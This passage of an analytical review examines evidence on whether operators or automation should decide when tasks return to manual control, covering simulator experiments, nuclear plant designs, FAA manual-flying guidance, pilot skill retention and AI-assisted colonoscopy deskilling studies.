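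### The case for leaving it to the operator

Operators often know things that no trigger measures. A controller may know that a colleague is about to take half the traffic, or may be in the middle of giving an instruction that a change of control would interrupt. Operators also dislike surprises, and 78.2% of the 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* had been surprised by automation at some point. The pilots strongly preferred automation that acts only with their explicit consent, most often citing control as the reason. When time pressure and workload were high and the task was less critical, their preference shifted towards automation that acts on its own.

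That shift makes sense when automation takes over tasks to relieve a busy pilot, who has little time to approve each offer of help. It doesn't support forcing pilots to take tasks back, which adds work. The survey also measured pilots' preferences, which may differ from what helps them catch failures.

Consent protects the operator only if the operator understands the proposal. If a pilot approves every proposal without checking it, the system can in effect force a transfer. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight descents, varying the time pressure, the display and the type of conflict to see how these affected the pilots' ability to make informed decisions about the automation's proposed goals and actions.

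Deciding when to switch also takes effort. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* compared a car that changed its own steering sensitivity with one in which the driver pressed a button. The researchers expected the automatic version to reduce workload because drivers could concentrate on driving. Consistent with this, students in Bailey and colleagues' study who had an automation button rated their workload higher than their yoked partners who had none.

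### Why an operator may not take a task back

The main argument against letting operators decide is that they have trouble noticing their own complacency. People who don't know what they have missed have no obvious reason to ask for manual control of the gauges, especially if their other work is going well.

Pilots would probably also be reluctant to take automated tasks back. One of the Navy programme's guidelines recommended automating the more difficult or less rewarding tasks, because pilots tend to prefer the others and would implicitly consent to the automation. By the same reasoning, returning tasks to manual control would give pilots the ones they least want.

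Fatigue may make the problem worse. In another paper in Morrison's collection, Harris, Hancock and Arthur had eight students work on a version of the task battery for 100 minutes. The students could automate the tracking task by pressing a joystick button during two 20-minute periods, one starting after 20 minutes and the other after an hour. Average use fell from 280 seconds in the first period to 168 in the second, while the average fuel error more than doubled, from 522 to 1,178 gallons. The students with the largest fuel errors used the automation most in the first period, but students with large errors seldom used it in the second. Harris and colleagues concluded that tired people use optional automation poorly, and suggested letting the system start it when pilots are fatigued.

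This is weak evidence, because there were only eight students and the drop in use was not statistically significant. Causation could also run the other way, since students who kept tracking by hand had less time for the fuel. The students were also choosing whether to accept relief. Someone too tired to press a button for help may be even less likely to ask for more work, but the experiment didn't test that.

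These weaknesses make a case for forced transfer. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted driving, describes a system that detects an inattentive person and lowers the level of automation or returns full control to re-engage them. But the system would then return control to someone who is not paying attention. That may be acceptable when the task involves four engine gauges and a computer is available as backup, but it could be disastrous in a car at speed.

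Hilburn and colleagues suggested splitting authority by workload. Under high workload the machine might make the better choice, and under low workload the person might be the better judge of whether automation is needed. They reasoned that people's own reports detect underload better than performance measures do. This division would suit boredom better than complacency, because people can notice that they are bored without knowing that they have missed faults.

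### Two Navy experiments on authority

Hilburn and colleagues wrote that researchers widely assumed operator control was better but had almost no evidence for it. Their fourth experiment was an early attempt to gather some. People managed the fuel and monitored the gauges by hand throughout four 20-minute sessions, and only the tracking task could switch between manual and automatic control. In two sessions the participant decided when to automate it. In the other two the computer switched it on a schedule that another participant had chosen, and a message on the screen warned of each change.

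Participants switched between 3 and 10 times per session. On a combined score for the tasks, automation made performance slightly worse under both arrangements, but less so when participants were in control. Performance also got worse as the number of switches rose. The analysis was preliminary, and the paper gives neither the number of participants nor any significance tests for these results.

The yoked schedules gave both arrangements the same number and timing of switches, which made the comparison fair in that respect. But a schedule taken from another person represents computer control poorly, because it is unrelated to what the recipient is doing, whereas a real trigger would be designed to respond to it. The experiment therefore compared people's own timing with arbitrary timing, and a good trigger might have eliminated the difference.

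The link between switching and poor performance is also hard to interpret. Each automated period lasted two minutes, so people who switched more also spent more time under automation. In the sessions they controlled, those who were struggling may have turned on the automation more often. The sessions with borrowed schedules would give a better test, because participants did not choose the number of switches, but Hilburn and colleagues did not report those sessions separately.

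The two-minute limit is the most important detail for returns to manual control, because even in the "operator control" sessions participants decided only when automation started, and tracking returned to them when the time ran out. The tracking automation was also completely reliable, so there were no failures for participants to miss. The result is modest evidence that people should choose when automation takes over a task, but it leaves open who should decide when it stops.

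The fifth experiment came closer to that question, since one of its three groups could refuse a return to manual control. The preliminary results showed no clear advantage for any group, but they don't establish that a right to refuse is harmless, because Hilburn and colleagues did not report how many people used it. If everyone accepted the return of the gauges, that group had the same experience as the group whose returns were compulsory.

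The effect of letting operators refuse a return to manual control depends on who refuses, so counting refusals would not be enough. Suppose half the operators detect 60% of failures and would gain nothing from a return, while the other half detect 10% and would rise to 64%. Returning the task to everyone lifts the average from 35% to 62%, as in the single-return experiment. If only half the operators accept, the average stays at 35% when they are the good monitors but reaches 62% when they are the poor ones. An experiment on refusal therefore needs each person's detection rate before the offer and some way of learning how those who refused would have done if they had accepted.

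### Suggestions and mandates

Clamann compared consent with forced transfer more directly. Forty people did a simulated air traffic control task together with a gauge-monitoring task, and their performance on the gauges determined when the control task should switch between manual and automated control. The computer suggested each switch in one trial and imposed it in the other. During automated periods, people did significantly better when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. The results did not show the drop in performance that Clamann had expected from suggestions when the automation helped with analysis or decisions. Clamann had expected it because people would have to consider each proposal on top of demanding work.

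Part of that advantage may come from selection. If people could decline a suggestion, they had agreed to the automated periods in the suggestion trial, probably at convenient moments, whereas the mandated periods also included inconvenient ones. This selection is a real benefit of asking in practice, but it could disappear if the operator eventually had to accept a certain amount of automation or manual work.

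Sauer, Kao and colleagues (2011) used much longer sessions to study authority over switching. In *Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress*, they trained 60 people for four hours on a highly automated process-control simulation and then tested them for another four, partly in loud noise. All participants chose the level of automation themselves, but one group had a free choice, another received prompts, and the third faced a forced choice. In a forced choice, the system requires a decision but the operator chooses the level, which places it somewhere between consent and forced transfer.

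All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. Forced choice had marginal advantages over the other two, which is mildly encouraging for designers who want operators to reconsider a long automated period without deciding for them. But the move towards automation under the stress of noise also illustrates the difficulty of leaving operators to decide when to return to manual control.

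Sauer and colleagues (2012) compared adaptable automation with two adaptive versions, one triggered by events and the other by the operator's performance. Thirty-six people trained for three hours and took a four-hour test in noise and in quiet. No arrangement produced clearly better performance. But with 12 people in each group, the difference between any two groups would be uncertain by about 0.85 standard deviations either way, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

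The groups differed more clearly in how people worked and felt. Those who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either other group. Johnson cites both this experiment and a 2013 paper by Sauer and Wastell for this pattern. In the single-return experiment, the performance-based return also followed poor results, so it might have felt like a reprimand to anyone who understood the rule.

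Johnson attributes the lack of a performance benefit to a low-stress setting, but half of the comparison was between noise and quiet, so low stress can't be the whole explanation. The more active strategy is the finding most relevant to complacency, because an operator who keeps adjusting a system has to look at it. Sauer and colleagues did not find an overall performance gain to suggest that such operators also catch more of the system's failures.

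### The US Army study of voluntary and forced handoffs

The US Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues is the most detailed recent comparison of voluntary and forced transfers of control. All 24 aviators worked with both. In voluntary transfers, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking one back. In forced transfers, the aviator could neither start nor stop automation. Only the transparent display, not the opaque one, included a panel explaining the system's workload estimates.

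Voluntary handoffs improved comprehension. Vogl and colleagues concluded that they also increased trust, but that conclusion depends on counting less looking at the automated fuel task as more trust. While the computer was doing the task, aviators spent an average of about 13% of their looking time on it with voluntary handoffs and 26% with forced ones. This was the only trust measure that differed significantly on its own, and aviators' answers to the trust questionnaire hardly differed.

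Complacency researchers would treat the same change as a warning sign, because the computer made mistakes on the fuel task. Aviators who had handed over the task themselves may have felt they could safely ignore it, and they may have been right to, since every glance at an automated task takes attention from a manual one. Without a count of the failures they missed, nobody can tell whether they trusted the computer too much.

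The finding on displays is more doubtful. Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display raised workload and made multitasking less efficient, and they recommended opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. But their published averages don't fit this conclusion. Their table reverses the sign of the performance scores so that a higher number always means more workload. The figures below restore the original signs and average over the two kinds of handoff.

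| Measure | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| System monitoring score (higher is better) | 65% | 67% |
| Increase in pupil size over rest | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Workload rating after the session (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Workload rating during the session (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 |

The differences in multitasking and monitoring were statistically significant, and both favoured the transparent display. Workload ratings were almost the same. The researchers based their conclusion on a statistical combination of ten measures, and so many of the scores were reversed that the combined result would be easy to read backwards. The mistake could also be in the table. Their claim that aviators anticipated events better with the opaque display also conflicts with the average anticipation scores, which were 0.29 without the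 panel and 0.63 with it. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the study is a poor reason to hide an explanation from operators.

The evidence that voluntary handoffs improve comprehension is much stronger, but it doesn't settle who should control a return meant to counter complacency. Monitoring took about 20 minutes to deteriorate in the early experiments, and each of these sessions lasted only ten. The system proposed a return when estimated workload was low, not when an aviator had neglected a task. The researchers also didn't report how often aviators accepted the green suggestions, so we can't tell whether those who needed a task back agreed to take it.

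### Letting the operator choose the moment

A designer can divide authority between the operator and the system differently for each direction of transfer. When the automation could take over a task to relieve the operator, the studies mostly support asking the operator first, except in emergencies that leave no time to answer. When the automation hands a task back, the system could require the transfer but let the operator choose when it happens. It might announce that the gauges will return to manual control within the next ten minutes, and force the transfer only if the operator hasn't picked a moment by then.

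Giving operators ten minutes' notice, during which they could take the gauges back themselves, would keep much of what they seem to value. They could finish a radio call first, and in Montgomery's NASA experiments people pressed fewer wrong keys when they took a task back themselves. An operator who had forgotten about the gauges could not keep them automated indefinitely by ignoring the message. The ten minutes would also give the system time to lighten the operator's other work.

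The deadline is the weak point, because an operator who has not responded for ten minutes may be overloaded or unwell. Before forcing the transfer, the system would need some sign that the operator can take the task, such as a key press to acknowledge it. Without one, it is safer to leave the task automated and alert a colleague.

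## Evidence from cockpits, control rooms and other working systems

Giving operators a deadline for taking a task back has only been suggested, and much of the research on adaptive automation is also still at the proposal stage. No study seems to have compared how many failures operators miss under adaptive and static automation in a working cockpit or control room. There is less evidence as conditions get closer to those of a working system.

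| Setting | Closest evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Students in simplified simulators | Dozens of experiments, some with static automation as the comparison and a few with yoked controls | Experienced operators, rare failures and real consequences |
| Professionals in realistic simulators | Fourteen Italian air traffic controllers had higher vigilance scores with adaptive than with fixed automation | Automation failures for the controllers to detect |
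| Field trials | The US Army flight-tested an adaptive aid for helicopter crews | Returns to manual control meant to improve monitoring |
| Operational outcomes | Airline pilots practise manual flying | A count of the automation failures that crews catch because of it |

The naval officers and assistants who did better with adaptive support also worked in a realistic setting, but that support was meant to reduce their workload. The main exception to the pattern in the table is the test that returned a task to experienced pilots once. Their automation did fail, but only in a desktop task.

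### Nuclear plants and the 2020 review

The question matters in practice to the nuclear industry because new reactor designs rely on more automation and fewer staff. For *Adaptive automation*, a 2020 review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins of Brookhaven National Laboratory read the published research, consulted specialists and visited a company that was designing a plant. (An unrelated study of distracted driving has the same title.)

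O'Hara and Higgins concluded that adaptive automation generally improves task performance, but the studies they describe had mixed results on whether it beats static automation. In two simulations by Calhoun and colleagues, people supervising several uncrewed aircraft analysed images better when the level of automation changed with their performance than when it stayed fixed. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, using a simulated ground vehicle, found that high levels of automation helped however busy people were, and that switching between levels hurt performance when they were busiest. Several other favourable studies compared adaptive automation only with manual work. As O'Hara and Higgins point out, such a comparison can't show whether the benefit came from adapting the automation or simply from having it.

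O'Hara and Higgins found only one direct test of adaptive automation's effect on the detection of automation failures, the 1996 paper by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy on the ten-minute return to manual control. They called the support for adaptive automation tentative and "quite limited". It may be even weaker than that, because Jones's 2007 dissertation and the 2013 experiment by Stader and colleagues had both looked for a carry-over benefit and found none. O'Hara and Higgins evidently missed both studies. They also described the 1996 experiment's performance-based condition almost backwards, as one in which people got the automation back only if their manual monitoring was poor. Their own definition of adaptive automation excludes changes made on a fixed schedule, so the model-based group, which was half of the 1996 experiment, arguably falls outside it.

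The evidence on recovery is even more indirect, because participants in the 1996 experiment only had to report a fault, not deal with its consequences. O'Hara and Higgins relied on research into static automation, including Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues' meta-analysis of 18 studies. It found that more automation tends to improve performance while the automation works and to worsen performance when it fails. Adaptive automation might reduce this trade-off by giving operators regular experience of lower levels. In a study by Ryser, trainee operators who practised on a simulated chemical plant at several levels of automation understood the automation's role better than trainees who had worked mainly at one level. But the level changed between practice trials, not during the work, and understanding automation better does not necessarily mean that operators will notice when it fails.

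O'Hara and Higgins acknowledged limits in applying this research to nuclear plants. Most of the studies used simplified desktop versions of drone control or air traffic control, and most participants were students with little training. A plant has a professional crew, much more complicated displays, and maintenance and engineering staff to call on. They considered the research useful for developing ideas early in a design, but wanted the results confirmed with professionals in real settings. It isn't clear in which direction the laboratory results mislead, because professionals know their equipment far better than students do but also supervise it for years and see it fail much less often.

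The review describes three plant designs with flexible automation:

- General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor lets operators choose between manual operation, step-by-step guidance and automatic operation for normal plant tasks. Even in automatic operation, the system cannot change safety-related equipment and has to ask the operator to do it.
- Électricité de France developed a prototype on a plant simulator in which operators chose how much of each procedure to automate. O'Hara and Higgins found no published evaluation of it.
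- NuScale, which was designing a plant with up to 12 small reactors, divided automated start-up into sequences. At the end of each one, operators would check the result before starting the next.

O'Hara and Higgins classify these as adaptive systems commanded by the operator, which makes them adaptable automation in this report's terms. Their use in a plant design is therefore little evidence about whether a system should decide when to return a task. General Electric's system does make one change on its own, reverting to manual operation after a reactor shutdown, a turbine trip or another abnormal event. This event-triggered return comes after something has already gone wrong, when the crew is likely to be busy. It keeps the automation from acting outside the conditions it was designed for, but it does not help keep the crew alert beforehand.

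NuScale's plans came closer to a scheduled return to manual control. When O'Hara and Higgins visited in 2016, the company intended to have operators periodically perform normally automated tasks by hand, which it said was to prevent loss of skill. The design was unfinished, so the visit provides evidence of what the designers thought sensible but not of how the practice worked with operators.

### What the pooled effect sizes mean

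Johnson's 2025 meta-analysis seems to offer firmer evidence, because it combines 35 studies into a few numbers. The average benefit of adaptive automation was about 0.35 for task performance and 0.30 for safety and failure management. These numbers are values of Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) ÷ *SD*.

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores with and without adaptive automation, *SD* is the pooled standard deviation of individual scores, and *J* is a correction for small samples that is usually just below 1. If scores are normally distributed, a *g* of 0.35 means that the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64% of the people without it.

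The effect on missed failures is modest. If individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a *g* of 0.30 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55) would correspond to a gain of 6 points (1 to 11). The gain in the single-return experiment was about 27 points. The conversion only gives a sense of scale, since the safety category covers more than detection.

Johnson's average combines comparisons of adaptive automation with static automation and with manual work, which matters more than the size of the average. If any kind of automation improved performance by 0.5 standard deviations over manual work, and making it adaptive added nothing, an average with 70% manual comparisons would still show a benefit of 0.35. Readers cannot check the real proportion because Johnson does not list the 35 studies or give their individual results.

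The reporting is approximate in other ways too. The confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, although the data for all three were unlikely to be equally precise. Johnson planned to report how much the results varied between studies, but didn't. That variation could be large. If 35 studies, each with two groups of 15 people, had all measured the same underlying effect, the interval would extend only about 0.12 either way. The reported intervals are twice as wide, which suggests that fewer studies contributed to each average, or that adaptive automation helped a lot in some settings and hardly at all in others. In the second case, the average would be a poor guide for designers to the effect in a particular system.

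None of the studies measured long-term retention of skills. Two had people perform the task by hand after using adaptive or static support. One found no difference between the groups, and the other found slightly worse manual performance after adaptive support. These two short, conflicting tests can't establish Johnson's conclusion that well-designed adaptive automation safeguards skills.

### Planned manual flying

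Airlines have dealt with skill loss for much longer, and their remedy looks like a return to manual control because pilots switch off some of the automation and fly by hand. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, encourages this in *Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding circular for airlines and other commercial operators.

The advice took a long time to reach this form. In 1996, an FAA team reported weaknesses in how crews managed automation and kept track of their situation. A working group of regulators, manufacturers and researchers updated that report in 2013. The FAA issued a safety alert on manual flying the same year and revised it in 2017, according to the trade article *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. The circular followed in November 2022, and the FAA still lists it as active.

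The FAA observes that pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, and that fading manual skills are a possible danger, according to analyses of accidents and incidents. It wants airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. The captain decides when, considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the condition of the aircraft. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as a ban on manual flying at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

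Practice of this kind should help a pilot fly well when they have to take over, perhaps months later. The return-to-manual experiments looked at whether a period of manual control counters complacency, so that people notice a failure after the automation has resumed. A pilot could easily gain one benefit without the other, for instance by flying a perfect manual approach and then failing to monitor the autopilot on the next flight.

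The best time to fly by hand also depends on the purpose. A captain who wants practice can choose a quiet arrival in good weather, while a pilot who has stopped checking the instruments needs to be re-engaged at that moment, quite possibly during a long cruise. Departures and arrivals already demand much attention, so flying them by hand may do little to improve monitoring in the hours between.

### Which manual skills fade

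In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which flying skills pilots need practice to keep. Sixteen airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Another 747 pilot acted as copilot and carried out routine requests but offered no advice. The table gives some of the results.

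| Task without the usual automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on course during a hand-flown arrival | 1 of 48 course assignments |
| Keep to the assigned altitude during that arrival | 5 of 48 altitude assignments |
| Tune a radio navigation station | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |

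The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that the navigation computer normally performs for them, such as working out where they were and what came next. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without making any of the errors that the researchers scored.

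Casner and colleagues also disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many were slow to work out what. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots never checked the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

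These results suggest that hand-flying alone does not exercise the skills most at risk. A pilot who follows the flight director by hand still leaves the planning to the computer. The FAA partly addresses this by recommending practice with different combinations of systems switched off and by stressing mental as well as physical skills. However, the captain decides whether to choose the harder combinations.

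The study has an important limitation, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no group from less automated aircraft to compare them with. They inferred the decline in navigation skills from the pilots' thorough early training and lack of recent practice. That is plausible, but some of the pilots might never have been very good at navigating.

A larger study also raises doubts about how well pilots retain hand-flying skills. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. The two studies' findings may conflict less than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to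 matter operationally, and all their pilots flew the same type of large aircraft. A finer measure and a short-haul comparison group could reveal a decline that their study would miss.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so whether they were thinking about the flight. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when they followed the flight director by hand, and 7% when they flew by hand without it. Manual flying therefore seems to keep pilots' attention on the flight while they are doing it. The researchers did not test whether this benefit carried over after the autopilot came back on.

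Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), but with only 16 pilots the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 0.1 to 0.8). The researchers suggest that pilots who follow the computer's work attentively keep their own skills fresh, though less capable pilots might be more prone to distraction for other reasons. If the researchers are right, a return to manual control that improved monitoring would also preserve skill, but nobody has yet measured this benefit.

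### A military helicopter and driver assistance

Military programmes brought adaptive automation closer to operational use than the laboratory studies did. In the 1990s the US Army developed the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for attack helicopters. Its software inferred what the two crew members were trying to do, then adjusted their displays and took over some tasks accordingly. The crew could see and correct these inferences. The Army flight-tested the system on a modified Apache late in the decade.

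The flight tests showed that such a system could work outside a simulator. But it was designed to help a busy crew, so the tests are evidence about relieving workload rather than re-engaging a crew that is monitoring poorly. The programme was a technology demonstration, and the complete system does not appear to have entered regular service. Two decades later, O'Hara and Higgins still found few adaptive systems in real operation and called for more demonstrations to prove the concept.

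Some cars already return control to inattentive drivers. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed but require constant supervision by the driver. Drivers said the car sometimes withdrew assistance because sensors that detect hands on the steering wheel indicated that they weren't paying attention. Some said this had happened while they were supervising properly.

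This forced return is meant to stop people from using assistance without supervising it, and it may also deter them from trying. It could do both without making the driver a better monitor when assistance resumes. The sensor is a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else, and some users have tricked it. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited drivers mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts and asked why assistance had ended, not whether they supervised it better afterward. The interviews show that forced returns happen and sometimes annoy attentive people, but they can't show how often, or whether the returns prevent crashes.

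### Obstacles to returning tasks in real work

Few systems return tasks to manual control, partly because the evidence is weak, but also because a regulator has to approve every arrangement the system can produce. If five tasks can each be manual or automated, there are 32 possible arrangements and 160 possible changes between them, even if only one task changes at a time. A designer can rule many of these out, but that makes the system less adaptive. O'Hara and Higgins found no guidance on how many arrangements operators can manage, where to set the thresholds that trigger a change or how long each arrangement should last, so a company can't easily tell what it would need to prove.

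Adaptive systems can also be hard to predict. Studies of existing flight computers show that pilots often fail to notice when the automation changes mode. They may then act as if the computer were still doing something it has stopped doing. An adaptive system adds changes that the operator can't easily anticipate, because they depend on the operator's performance or brain activity. A fixed timetable is much easier to learn and certify, which is a practical argument for model-based return even if individually timed return would work slightly better.

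Staffing could be a bigger obstacle than either. Labour makes up well over half of a typical nuclear plant's operating and maintenance costs, and designers of small reactors hope to save money by automating more of the work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted NuScale's proposal to run up to 12 reactors from one control room with a minimum of six licensed operators. If operators took back one task on each of the 12 reactors for ten minutes every hour, and each task needed one person's full attention, the manual work would take two hours of labour every hour, equivalent to two of the six operators. A company that automated to employ fewer people would have few operators to spare for manual work.

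Legal responsibility also favours leaving the choice to operators. O'Hara and Higgins note that a machine can have the authority to act but people remain responsible for the result. The FAA likewise holds pilots responsible for the flight path, whatever the automation is doing. If a captain chooses to fly by hand and makes a mistake, it is fairly clear who made the decision, but if the system had forced the captain to take over, the manufacturer and the airline could have to explain why it did so at that moment. This may help explain why the plant designs let operators choose the level of automation for normal work, and why the FAA leaves manual flying to the captain's judgement.

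Finally, operators lose the automation's advantages during manual periods. The FAA notes that some conditions and airspace procedures require the autopilot because they need precise flying. Otherwise, a small loss of precision may be acceptable in exchange for practice, and airlines can avoid even that by moving some of the practice to a simulator. Manual periods meant to restore attention can't be moved to a simulator, because the operator has to be watching the real system when it fails.

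## Withholding AI assistance from clinicians, analysts and reviewers

Doctors, airport screeners and programmers can become complacent about an AI's mistakes, much as people in the flight simulation did about the gauges, and several writers have proposed taking the AI away from them now and then. An airline loses little when a captain flies an arrival by hand in good weather, but a hospital that switches off an AI aid for a morning may send patients home with growths that the aid would have found.

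Four different practices come up in this discussion.

| Practice | What the person does | What it costs the case in hand |
|---|---|---|
| AI-free cases or sessions | Does the whole task with the AI switched off, usually for a known period | The AI's help |
| Unaided judgement first | Commits to an answer before seeing the AI's | Some time |
| Random withholding | Works without the AI on cases picked by chance | The AI's help |
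| Planted errors | Works as usual, while some cases contain a fake target or a wrong AI answer that the organisers know about | Little, if the organisers remove the plant in time |

AI-free sessions and random withholding closely resemble a return to manual control, because the person temporarily takes back the whole job. Asking for an unaided judgement first permanently changes how person and machine share the work, since the AI still checks every case. Planted errors leave the AI on throughout and give people a reason to keep looking for errors. They are more like the training in which Bahner and colleagues let people experience an aid's failures.

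Random withholding can also mislead users, because many aids only mark what looks suspicious. An unmarked image could mean either that the AI found nothing or that it was off, and someone who doesn't know which may be wrongly reassured. The system therefore has to show when the AI is off, so random withholding means that users knowingly work without AI at unpredictable times.

### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after its introduction

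Most of the recent debate comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. AI software analyses the video and marks possible polyps on the screen. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Unlike the detection rate in the monitoring experiments, this rate does not show how many targets the person missed.

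Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. A trial at these centres switched the AI on or off by date, so each had AI days and AI-free days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

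The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69).

This is evidence about how well doctors work without AI once they are used to having it. It does not test AI-free days as a remedy, although the doctors had many such days, and 47% of the colonoscopies analysed after AI was introduced were done without it. If AI did erode their performance, it did so despite this unaided work, which slightly weakens the case that regular AI-free days protect skill. But no group used AI every day, and such a group might have got even worse.

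The study also does not show whether doctors supervise the AI better after a day without it, which would correspond to the carry-over benefit in the gauge experiments. A trial that allocates AI by date could test this by comparing AI days that follow an AI-free day with those that follow another AI day. The researchers would need to know which polyps the AI had missed, perhaps from a second colonoscopy immediately after the first.

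### Other explanations for the fall

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials to check their result, and their critics give good reasons for caution. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired.

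That objection is probably weaker than it looks, because the two totals count only diagnostic colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland suspending its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have done more diagnostic colonoscopies and fewer screening ones, without doing many more in total.

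The same fact strengthens a different objection, because patients from a waiting list may differ from those the centres saw before. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 35% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 40% afterwards. Doctors also find less, with or without AI, when they hurry the inspection of the bowel while pulling the camera out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that the study did not report how long this stage took, which is known as withdrawal time.

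The results from the AI days make the fall harder to interpret. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If nothing else had changed, a similar gain would have taken the Polish doctors to about 36%. The study doesn't establish which of two possible explanations is right. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate both with and without the AI, or the doctors may have become so much less watchful that the AI only partly made up for it.

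Osmani also doubts that doctors with more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. A change in habits seems more likely to me than losing the ability to recognize an adenoma.

 A habit should also recover faster than a lost skill once the AI has gone.

### Follow-up studies from 2026

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of permanently removing AI. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp was an adenoma.

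| Group | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a lasting fall of about five percentage points, so the trial makes a large permanent loss unlikely but can't rule out a moderate one. The result for the less experienced group is less certain because three of its doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

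The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when unaided work was measured, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If a drop in unaided performance depends on current AI use, it could disappear once the AI is withdrawn. The experienced Norwegians also found no more with AI than without it, so they may have paid it too little attention to become dependent on it.

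The Norwegian trial needed one more phase to test withholding as a remedy. Giving the doctors the AI back and counting the polyps it missed could have shown whether a period without it had made them better supervisors.

A longer Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found that their unaided detection did not decline. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that doctors in the study who worked without AI also found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, patients would benefit from being examined without it. But the study was observational, and a low *p*-value is evidence against chance but doesn't rule out differences between the patients. Invasive cancers are often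 hard to overlook, so I suspect the twofold difference comes more from the patients than from the software.

### Proposals for AI-free practice

Doctors have proposed several responses to the Polish result, all untested. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation, and want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. In the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for periodic AI-off sessions for trainees. They cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was helping, as if they were waiting for its marks.

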